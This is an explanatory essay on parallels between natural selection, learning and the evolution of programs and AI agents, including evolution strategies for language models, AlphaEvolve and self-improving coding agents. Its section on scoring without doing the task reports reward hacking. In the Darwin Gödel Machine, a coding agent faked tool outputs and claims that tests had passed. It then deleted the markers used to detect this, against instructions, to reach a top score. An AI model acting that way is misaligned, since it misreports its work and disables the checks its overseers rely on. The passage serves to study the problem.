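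John Campbell concludes that natural selection literally is Bayesian inference. He quotes Frank's earlier view that the analogy "has never developed into a coherent framework" that helped much in understanding selection. The correspondence lets researchers carry theorems from one field to the other. But the person is trying to find out which one of the three hypotheses about the bag is true, whereas the three beak sizes in a population are not true or false. A type of animal can also become less fit by becoming common, while believing a hypothesis does not change how well it predicts the next ball.

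### Learning from reward

Simple learning from reward follows nearly the same rule. Suppose a rat has three levers that deliver food on 20%, 40% and 60% of presses, and it currently chooses them with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After each rewarded press, the probability of choosing that lever moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and the other two probabilities shrink by a tenth. After an unrewarded press, all three probabilities stay the same.

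On 15% of trials the rat presses the best lever and gets food, which raises that lever's probability by 0.075. On 25% of trials it gets food from another lever, which lowers the best lever's probability by 0.025. The average change is therefore +0.005. In general, if *p* is the probability of choosing a lever, *u* its average reward, *ū* the average reward over all the rat's choices and *η* the size of the step, here 0.1, the average change is

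*ηp*(*u* − *ū*)

In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that learning of this kind closely follows the replicator rule over any fixed period if the steps are small enough.

The match is only approximate, because the rat tries one lever at a time and its rewards depend partly on luck. Given enough time, it can even settle permanently on the 40% lever, since it gets no rewards from a lever it has stopped pressing. Genetic drift can likewise fix an inferior variant in a small population.

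### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank extends the comparison from these simple learners to most of the methods used in machine learning. He rearranges the Price equation into what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δ*θ̄* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ̄* is the average value of a trait or, in a computer model, of an adjustable number called a parameter. The birds can again supply values for the terms:

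- *f*, the force, is the slope of performance against the trait, which is 0.25 per millimetre for the birds.
- *M*, the metric, determines how far a given slope moves the average. In a population it is the variance of the trait, here 2 mm², so *Mf* is 0.5 mm. With several traits, *M* also includes how they vary together.
- *b*, the bias, covers changes in the trait itself during transmission. In the case where only the chicks of 12 mm birds fell short, *b* is −0.15 mm. Frank would split this into the plain average of −0.1 mm and a further −0.05 mm because the affected birds have more chicks than others.
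- *ξ*, the noise, averages zero. Genetic drift belongs here, and so does the effect of training a network on randomly chosen data.

With no noise, the average beak grows by 0.35 mm.

*Gradient descent* has the same form without a population. A neural network has one set of parameters, *f* is the exact slope of its performance at that point, and *M* is a step size that the programmer chooses. Newton's method sets *M* by how sharply the slope changes, taking longer steps where it changes slowly and shorter ones where it changes quickly. Some popular training methods add momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of earlier steps and counts as part of *b*.

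Frank extends the formula from populations to single networks by imagining variants packed ever more tightly around their average. The slope across the population then approaches the slope at one point. But the variance also shrinks towards zero, and a population with no variance stops evolving. The formula still works for gradient descent only because the programmer's step size replaces the variance.

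The law is a way of dividing any change into parts and, as Frank writes, "not an empirical hypothesis". It can reveal useful differences between processes. For example, strong selection uses up the variation it acts on, while some search programs are designed to keep their variation wide. But processes that share an equation can work differently. The same formula for exponential growth describes both bacteria that divide and savings that earn interest. The shared equation therefore does not establish that a learner contains a population, that anything inside it is copied, or that its changes arise blindly.

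### Is gradient descent trial and error?

Suppose a network has a single parameter *x* and its score is −(*x* − 3)², which is highest at *x* = 3. At *x* = 1 the slope is 4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves *x* to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, and the score rises from −4 to −2.56. It uses the slope to choose this move, without first trying 1.4 or any other new value. A trial-and-error program might have tested both 0.6 and 1.4 and kept the one with the higher score.

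Gradient descent is therefore not trial and error in the sense used here, since it has no rival candidates and calculates which way to go. The random choice of training data only makes the calculated direction less accurate, and the program keeps each step whether or not it helps. Arthur's broader conditions for cumulative selection do cover gradient descent. Engineers add trial and error when they train several networks with different settings and keep the best.

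Reward-based training of language models combines trial and error with calculated changes. The model produces several answers to a question, and a program scores them. These answers are trials, though hardly blind ones, since they draw on what the model has already learned. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average, then calculates how to change the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely.

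*Evolution strategies* make random changes to the parameters instead. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust every parameter of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes, scored the copies, and added the changes to the original, weighting each by how far its copy scored above or below average. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. The task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reward-based method they tried reached 32.5%.

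That advantage may depend on the set-up. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies came within three or four percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) says the same study also found that models trained with evolution strategies lost more of their earlier abilities, probably because the updates were larger and changed more of the parameters.

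In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, again with 30 altered copies per round. Early on, many copies beat the original. Later, every copy was worse than the original, yet the original kept improving, which is odd for a method that looks like plain variation and selection.

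Suppose, for example, that a model's score is −(*x* − 1)² minus the sum of the squares of very many other parameters. All the parameters, including *x*, are now 0, so the score is −1. Two altered copies each change the other parameters in unrelated ways, which lowers each copy's score by 0.5. One copy also moves *x* to 0.1 and scores −1.31, while the other moves *x* to −0.1 and scores −1.71. Both are worse than the original, but the difference between their scores indicates that *x* should increase.

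The next step is to subtract the worse copy's changes from the better copy's, halve the result, and apply a fifth of it to the original. This changes *x* by 0.02. The changes to the other parameters partly cancel, lowering the score by only 0.01, so overall the score rises to about −0.970. Applying a fifth of the better copy's changes alone would raise it less, to about −0.980.

Dailey and colleagues found the same in real models. The model improved less when they followed only the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal update, than when they combined all 30. In their analysis, combining *N* copies preserves the useful part of the change and shrinks the useless part by a factor of √*N*, or about 5.5 for 30 copies. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the original, but the model improved more slowly because noise obscured the differences between copies.

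The weighted sum has the form of the selection term in the Price equation, a covariance between score and change, and it moves the model as selection moves the average of a population. But in a population the next generation descends from particular survivors, and here no copy survives. The first evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one offspring with its parent and kept the better. With random changes this large, that rule would have made no progress once every copy was worse than its parent. The newer method also makes its changes blindly, but it uses the scores to estimate which direction would improve the model. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) likewise analyses the average update of a version that needs less computation as a filtered form of the gradient.

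*Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a simpler method that is much closer to ordinary selection. It makes many random changes to a trained model, keeps the versions that score best and combines their answers by vote. On large models this did about as well as GRPO and evolution strategies, because random changes that improve performance on a task are common around a large trained model and extremely rare around a small one. Most of the large model's ability therefore came from gradient descent, before selection began.

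In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and added random biases to its output scores instead. This worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. Selection and voting still contributed to the gains, but the variants did not need to be different models.

### How learning can speed up evolution

Learning can affect evolution even when nothing an animal learns passes to its young. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin was one of several people who proposed this in 1896, and biologists now call it the *Baldwin effect*. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of it.

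Each organism in the model has 20 switches in its brain, and only one of the roughly one million (2^20) combinations is useful. A gene sets each switch correctly, sets it wrongly or leaves it undecided. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter wrong and half undecided. Each organism gets 1,000 guesses at its undecided switches and stops if it finds the right combination. Its fitness ranges from 1, if it never succeeds, to 20, if it is born with every switch right.

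Without learning, 19 correct switches would be no better than none, so selection would have nothing to build on. Even an organism born with the right combination would probably lose it in its offspring, because mating mixes its genes with a partner's. With learning, organisms with more correct switches and no wrong ones find the combination sooner. These are the expected fitnesses of organisms with no wrong switches:

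| Undecided switches | Combinations to search | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 |

Learning turns an isolated fitness peak into a slope that selection can climb. Only about three of the 1,000 organisms started with no wrong switches, but that was enough for selection to act on. Within a few dozen generations, wrong settings almost disappeared and correct ones became common, although no organism inherited anything its parents had learned.

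Many switches remained undecided, perhaps because an organism with five undecided switches learns so quickly that, as the table shows, having them all set at birth would raise its fitness by only 3%. Learning can therefore also weaken selection on innate behaviour. Skinner similarly wrote that conditioning could replace natural selection of behaviour as well as supplement it. The model also assumes that organisms recognise the right combination when they find it, and that this combination doesn't change.

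### Passing on what was learned

Computer programs can pass on what they learn, because copying a trained program also copies its parameters. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adapts with and without this kind of inheritance. In its model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which leads to offspring in any generation. Nobody knows in advance which action will succeed, so a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action succeeds.

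They then change that probability for one action from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and the rest still follow the old one. The mismatch costs the old lineage about 8% of its growth each generation. The table gives the average number of generations needed to remove most of the population's loss, from 200,000 simulations:

| Loss removed | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
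|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 99.9% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

In the Darwinian case, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare adapted lineage takes over. Under the replicator rule, that lineage takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 individuals to half the population. If one individual in ten had been adapted at the start, removing 99% of the loss would have taken only about 55 generations. Because the model has no mutation, a population with no adapted individuals would never adapt.

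In the Lamarckian case the old lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour each generation and passing the improvement on. After 22 generations it has closed just over 90% of the gap (0.9^22 ≈ 0.098), which removes about 99% of the loss because the loss depends on the square of the gap. Learning is faster than natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation.

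In the agent-directed case, individuals also create variants of their behaviour before learning, and an evaluator picks the best one. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half. With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the extra step, which closes a quarter of the gap on average, and not from selection among variants. If a lone variant were as likely to move away from the best behaviour as towards it, this step would bring no progress on average.

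Lo and Zhao explicitly assume that learning and search always move in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best variant. They also examine an evaluator with the wrong target. Their figures count generations, not the resources used. If making a variant takes as many resources as a generation of learning, their formula implies that making one variant per generation roughly halves the long-run resources needed to adapt, while making ten requires more than not searching at all.

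## Evolving programs and agents on purpose

An *evolutionary algorithm* is a computer procedure that repeatedly varies candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. Engineers use them to design programs, robots and electronic hardware. Programs in Tierra and the BFF soup spread without being scored, but people who run evolutionary algorithms usually want a particular result, so they supply an *evaluator*, a test for choosing which variants to keep.

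### Two rounds of a small example

The programmer chooses how to represent a candidate, how to vary it, how to score it and which candidates to keep. The computer then repeatedly varies, scores and selects candidates until the result is good enough or the allotted computing time runs out.

Suppose a program has to fill a rucksack that can carry 10 kg. Five items weigh 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 kg and are worth 10, 7, 6, 3 and 1 points. A candidate is a string of five digits, with a 1 for each item packed and a 0 for each item left out. Its score is the total value of the packed items, or zero if they weigh more than 10 kg. In each round, the program keeps the two best strings and adds a copy of each with one random digit changed.

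| | Candidates (scores) | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10010 (13), 01001 (8), 00101 (7), 11100 (0) | 10010, 01001 |
| After one round | 10010 (13), 01001 (8), 10011 (14), 01000 (7) | 10011, 10010 |
| After two rounds | 10011 (14), 10010 (13), 00011 (4), 10110 (19) | 10110, 10011 |

The new string 10110 is the best possible packing, and its parent was only the second-best string of the previous round. The best string of that round, 10011, was on a local peak, because changing any one of its digits lowers the score. A program that kept only the best string would have stayed there.

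*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this kind of selection to a horse breeder mating the fastest animals and contrasts it with computer worlds like Tierra, where nobody specifies a result.

### Rewarding the steps

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, combines the two approaches. Its programs copy themselves one instruction at a time and compete for space, as in Tierra. The variation is blind because every instruction in the full set is equally likely to result from a copying error, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains. But researchers can also reward programs for doing calculations. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the reward is extra processor time, which lets a program copy itself faster.

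In 2003 Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. They chose EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and returns a 1 wherever the digits match. The only logical operation in Avida's language was NAND, which returns a 0 where both inputs have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NANDs to calculate EQU, and instructions to move the intermediate results to the right places.

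In 50 populations, the researchers rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU, with larger rewards for harder functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none.

The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier ones. No particular simpler function was essential, and some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first occurred.

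This experiment avoids the main flaw in Dawkins's *Hamlet* program, because no score measured how close a program was to EQU. The simpler functions were useful in themselves. But the researchers chose to make them useful, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often the steps towards a complex organ are useful in nature.

### Searching for novelty

Often nobody knows which steps to reward, and a score that measures closeness to the goal can reward the wrong ones. Researchers call this *deception*. Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate it in *Abandoning Objectives* with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in.

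They tested the problem with simulated robots in a maze. The maze had dead ends separated from the exit by only a wall, and a robot on the correct route had to begin by moving away from the exit. The usual approach of selecting the robots that finish closest to the exit therefore favoured those in the dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. A robot's score is

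*ρ* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ)/*k*

where the *d*s are the distances from its final position to the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier generations. If *k* is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. In the harder of their two main mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness did so in only 3 of 40.

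In novelty search, the first few robots to finish in a dead end score well because the place is new. Later robots that finish there score poorly, so selection favors those that finish elsewhere. Walls surround the maze, so the robots eventually run out of other new places and reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search seldom solved the maze.

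Novelty search also relies on a human choice. Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different if they finished in different places, which is a useful definition for a maze. If they had compared how often the robots turned left, selection would not have favoured robots that reached unexplored corridors.

### Language models as a source of variation

Random changes to ordinary computer code usually break it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early way to avoid this, Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code writes the changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind used a language model to write functions that helped solve an open scientific problem.

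Its later system, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, can change whole programs. It works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator.
2. The system builds a prompt that includes some of the better programs so far.
3. Two of Google's Gemini language models write new versions. The faster one contributes a wide range of ideas, and the more capable one contributes more considered suggestions.
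4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. A database stores them and selects the ones to include in later prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen had found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found its method by making 15 changes that improved a program that searches for such methods.

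Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a faster way to divide up one calculation cut the training time of Gemini itself by 1%.

By the following year, engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to design Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It had also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). There are also open-source alternatives, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

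### Why this variation is not blind

A language model trained on a huge amount of working code is much more likely to produce useful changes than a random process is, so the variation in these systems is not blind.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how strong this guidance is. The researchers studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program in a run, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically achieved 76% of the original's score. Random changes to the same code would be very unlikely to do this well so consistently.

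The models still can't predict which suggestions will work. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six generations from the starting program, and most of the other branches produced nothing useful. The process is therefore still trial and error, but the models guide the trials, and that guidance explains part of the result, as Godfrey-Smith's point about directed variation would suggest.

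Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the systems spent much of their effort on minor changes. The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers in a program. Edits that restructured a program were less common, though their odds of a higher score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

Some apparent discoveries may therefore come more from tuning numbers than from new ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard method and 24 tests per program. Of the 15 tuned programs, 13 matched or beat the final score of the run they came from. On one geometry problem, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program from the same run reached 0.886.

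### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the instructions, tools and software that let the model read files, run commands and check results. Because the harness is code, the agent can edit it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *Gödel machine* in 2003, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore tested each change instead. Their system starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round:

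1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and stronger agents go on to larger sets of up to 200.
4. The agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

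The language model stayed the same. The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that chose the best of several attempts at a task.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their parents, so the archive helped in the same way as keeping the second-best rucksack did.

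The gains also carried over to a model the system had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. This is good evidence that the changes were more than tricks suited to one model.

Later systems changed other parts of the procedure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. This measure resembles Pence and Ramsey's definition of fitness. In Hyperagents, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, which was fixed in the original.

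### Telling improvement from luck

The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose 20 equally good variants each have a 50% chance of solving any of 60 tasks. If each tries every task once, the best score will average about 62%. Keeping that variant brings no improvement, and its score will probably fall on a retest. If each variant tries every task five times, the best score will average only about 55%, so a lucky variant is less likely to look like an improvement.

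Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) designed *DarwinX* around this problem. They cite measurements in which one agent's SWE-bench score varied by 2.2 to 6 points between runs, often as much as a real improvement would add. DarwinX evolves only the harness, and it admits new variants readily but sets a high bar for trusting them.

For each task, the system compares how often the new variant and its parent succeed. It can accept the variant if the total gains exceed the total losses and those losses stay below a limit. For example, suppose the parent succeeds in none of three attempts on one task and all three on another, while the variant succeeds in two of three on both. The variant gains 2/3 on the first task and loses 1/3 on the second, for a net gain of 1/3. A language model also reviews the evidence before the system accepts the variant.

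The variant must then pass stricter tests before it can guide later rounds. Some of these tests repeat tasks that its ancestors could solve. The system also keeps weaker variants that solve unusual tasks and tries to merge variants with different strengths.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the evolved harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model from 75.5% to 83.2%, but selection and the final test used the same tasks. In another experiment, on TerminalWorld, they used separate tasks. The score on the selection tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the evolved agent solved only 28 of 41 new tasks, compared with 25 for the original, a difference that could easily be luck. Repeated testing reduces random error, but it can't prevent variants from becoming too specialised for the tasks used to select them.

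The strongest result came from WebArena-Infinity, which tests agents on websites. After the harness evolved on 300 invented tasks, the success rate on 1,260 separate test tasks rose from 43.5% to 93%, not counting successes that broke the rules. It is unclear whether merging variants helped, since the system rejected every merge in that run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 50% on SWE-bench now looks low. DarwinX evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench that scored 84.2% there with Claude Opus 4.8, but another harness had already scored 80.8% with the same model. Most of the difference between 2025 and 2026 therefore probably came from better language models.

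### Scoring well without doing the task

Selection favours whatever raises the score, including things the evaluator's designer did not want. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of this from researchers. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, expecting them to walk or crawl. Some became tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

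Another example comes from Avida, where Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. He found that the test always used the same input numbers and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He made the inputs random, but programs then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

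Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a similar case in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used, including reports that software had passed its tests. They ran a separate experiment to evolve agents that did this less. The system added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted this as imitating a tool and lowered the score.

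One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The model had no markers to imitate, so the evaluator found nothing wrong even though the false reports continued. Another agent scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution, which removed false reports from the text. An automatic procedure that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the first agent.

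This kind of exploitation happened even though the agents could not see the code that checked for false reports. It was more common when they could see the code, so hiding an evaluator can help.

Searching harder can make the problem worse. Lo and Zhao extend their model to include an evaluator with the wrong target. Making more variants then brings behaviour to that target sooner, while the measured score keeps improving. In their model, natural selection on actual offspring can eventually correct the error, but this may take a long time.

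But evolution does not always increase cheating. In the WebArena-Infinity experiment, 293 attempts broke the rules with the original harness and 17 with the evolved one. Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest that repeated testing removes fragile tricks, but acknowledge that safeguards in the software may also have helped. Repeated testing would not have caught the missing markers, because that trick worked every time.

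Some evaluators are much harder to exploit. Lo and Zhao describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents in September 2026 on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. After about 88 hours, the agents had proved that a smooth outside force can make a solution break down in finite time. They then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A false proof is very unlikely to pass this check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

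### Who sets the test

Zhang, Dai and colleagues used a form of selective breeding, because they chose the tasks and the rules for keeping a variant. They write that they mean "natural selection" literally, since nobody picks the winning variants by hand. But horse breeders also follow a rule when they breed only the horses with the fastest times.

Choosing a suitable test can be difficult too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead to valid solutions. The starting program and scoring code may be short, but they can contain a lot of human knowledge about the problem.

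In nature, no one has to write a test, and the success of one kind of organism often changes the conditions for others. A new plant can become food for an insect, which can become food for a bird. Researchers call evolution *open-ended* if it keeps producing new forms without settling on a final solution. A fixed benchmark works against this because once all the variants score 100%, it can no longer separate better ones from worse ones. Lenski's bacteria have kept improving even in a constant environment, but their growth rate, unlike a benchmark score, has no built-in maximum.

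Letting the test evolve as well can make artificial evolution more open-ended. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that programs in Avida became more complex when they evolved alongside parasites. But Lehman and Stanley note that such contests often stall. The two sides may repeat the same few strategies, get stuck on mediocre ones, or become so unequal that small improvements help neither.

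The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolves agents together with the evaluators that test them. This could keep the tests from becoming too easy, but the evaluators then need to be judged by a separate standard. Otherwise, agents and evaluators could improve by each other's measure without becoming more useful. People also supply these systems' computers and decide when to stop them, so whether the systems could evolve outside human direction depends on more than who writes the tests.

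## Where goal-directed behaviour comes from

Unlike evolved software, the first bacteria that swam towards food faced no test set by people. Their swimming is still *goal-directed behaviour*, because it reaches the same end from different starting points and corrects itself when disturbed. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word *teleonomy* for this goal-directedness in living things. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the word was meant to separate the goal-directedness of organisms, which evolution produces, from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan.

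### Marbles, thermostats, bacteria and people

The philosopher Ernest Nagel named two properties of goal-directed systems. *Plasticity* is reaching the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistence* is returning to course after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl seems to have both. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and if someone pushes it away, it rolls back.

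Nagel wanted to exclude the marble, so he also required a system to have several parts that respond to one another in a way that corrects errors. In a room with a thermostat, the heater comes on when the thermometer is colder than the setting and stays on until the thermometer reaches it. A candle next to the thermometer will therefore keep the heating off while the rest of the room gets cold. The marble can't be affected by a false reading like this, because gravity moves it without any part measuring how far it is from the bottom.

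| | Same end from different starts | Corrects itself | Has a part that detects how things are going | Has a setting or idea of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a temperature |
| *E. coli* | Often | Often | Yes | No |
| Person | Often | Often | Yes | Yes |

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure persistence as

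*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*)

where *G* is the number of moves towards the goal, *N* is the number of all moves, and *R* is the share that would go towards the goal by chance. *E. coli* in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end scored about 0.04 along most of its length. Since *R* was 0.5, only about 52% of their moves were in the right direction. A person feeling for a hidden heat source under a metal plate with one finger scored between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances.

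Lee and McShea measured plasticity by how much longer the path became as the starting distance increased. Each extra unit of distance added 1.4 units to the bacteria's path in one test and 5.7 to the person's. They warn against concluding that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the two set-ups were so different. They also had to leave out the bacteria that never reached the finish line.

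People fit Nagel's description less well than one might expect because, as Okasha points out, they get distracted, change their minds and give up. They can also search for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail, which cannot give off a signal to guide them. Okasha suggests that if goal-directed processes have anything important in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. Otherwise, people may just be projecting their own purposes onto processes that remind them of themselves. But if goal-directedness required an inner representation, *E. coli* would not qualify, even though its swimming is one of the best-understood examples of behaviour that looks goal-directed.

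### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating about six thin filaments. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a *run* of about one second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second. The next run starts in a roughly random direction. According to *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988), runs that happen to take the cell towards a higher concentration of an attractive chemical last longer, while other runs keep their usual length.

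A bacterium is so small that it can hardly find the right direction by comparing its two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that the concentration may differ by only one part in 10,000 between the two ends, even in a gradient that bacteria follow strongly. At low concentrations there may be only 60 molecules near each end, and that number would vary by about 13% by chance alone.

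An experiment with *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, showed that bacteria compare chemical concentrations over time rather than between their two ends. Researchers raised the concentration of an attractive chemical within a fifth of a second, then watched the cells in the evenly mixed liquid. Cells that compared their two ends would have swum normally, because the concentration was the same at both. Instead, the cells swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for several minutes. After a sudden drop in concentration, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover.

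In effect, an *E. coli* cell takes the average concentration of an attractant over the latest second and subtracts the average over the three seconds before that. If the earlier average is 10 units and the latest is 13, the difference is +3 and the cell becomes less likely to tumble. If the concentration has been 13 throughout, the difference is zero and the cell tumbles as often as usual. The cell's memory of earlier concentrations consists of chemical changes to its receptor proteins, which lag behind changes in the surroundings. Mutants without the enzymes that make and remove these chemical changes do not compare past and present this way, according to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986).

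A cell can move up the gradient even if its upward runs are only slightly longer than its downward runs. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres per second and can move only up or down the gradient. Its upward runs last 1.2 seconds, its downward runs 1 second, and each tumble 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction, with a tumble after each, takes the cell 24 micrometres up and 20 down. It gains 4 micrometres in 2.4 seconds, or about 1.7 micrometres per second. Berg reports the same average rate from a fuller simulation.

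This is trial and error within a few seconds. The cell tumbles blindly into new directions, and the change in concentration affects how long it keeps each one. It needs no representation of where the food is. In one experiment, Berg and a colleague used an enzyme to produce an attractive chemical evenly throughout the liquid. Runs became longer in every direction, even though no direction was better than any other. Natural selection produced this way of searching over many generations, and each cell uses it from the start without learning a better one.

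### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that searched for its own way to stay stable. His *homeostat* had four connected units, each with a swinging magnet. Each magnet's position affected the current to the others, so disturbing one moved them all. With some wirings the magnets returned to the centre, while with others they swung further and further away.

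When a magnet drifted too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had based on random numbers. The switches kept moving until the machine reached a combination that held all four magnets near the centre. If Ashby then reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the machine usually became unstable and the switches started moving again.

The homeostat therefore corrected disturbances in two ways. Ordinary feedback returned the magnets to the centre, and trial and error found a wiring in which the feedback worked. That wiring lasted without reproducing, because a stable machine no longer triggered its switches, much as durable objects last when fragile ones break.

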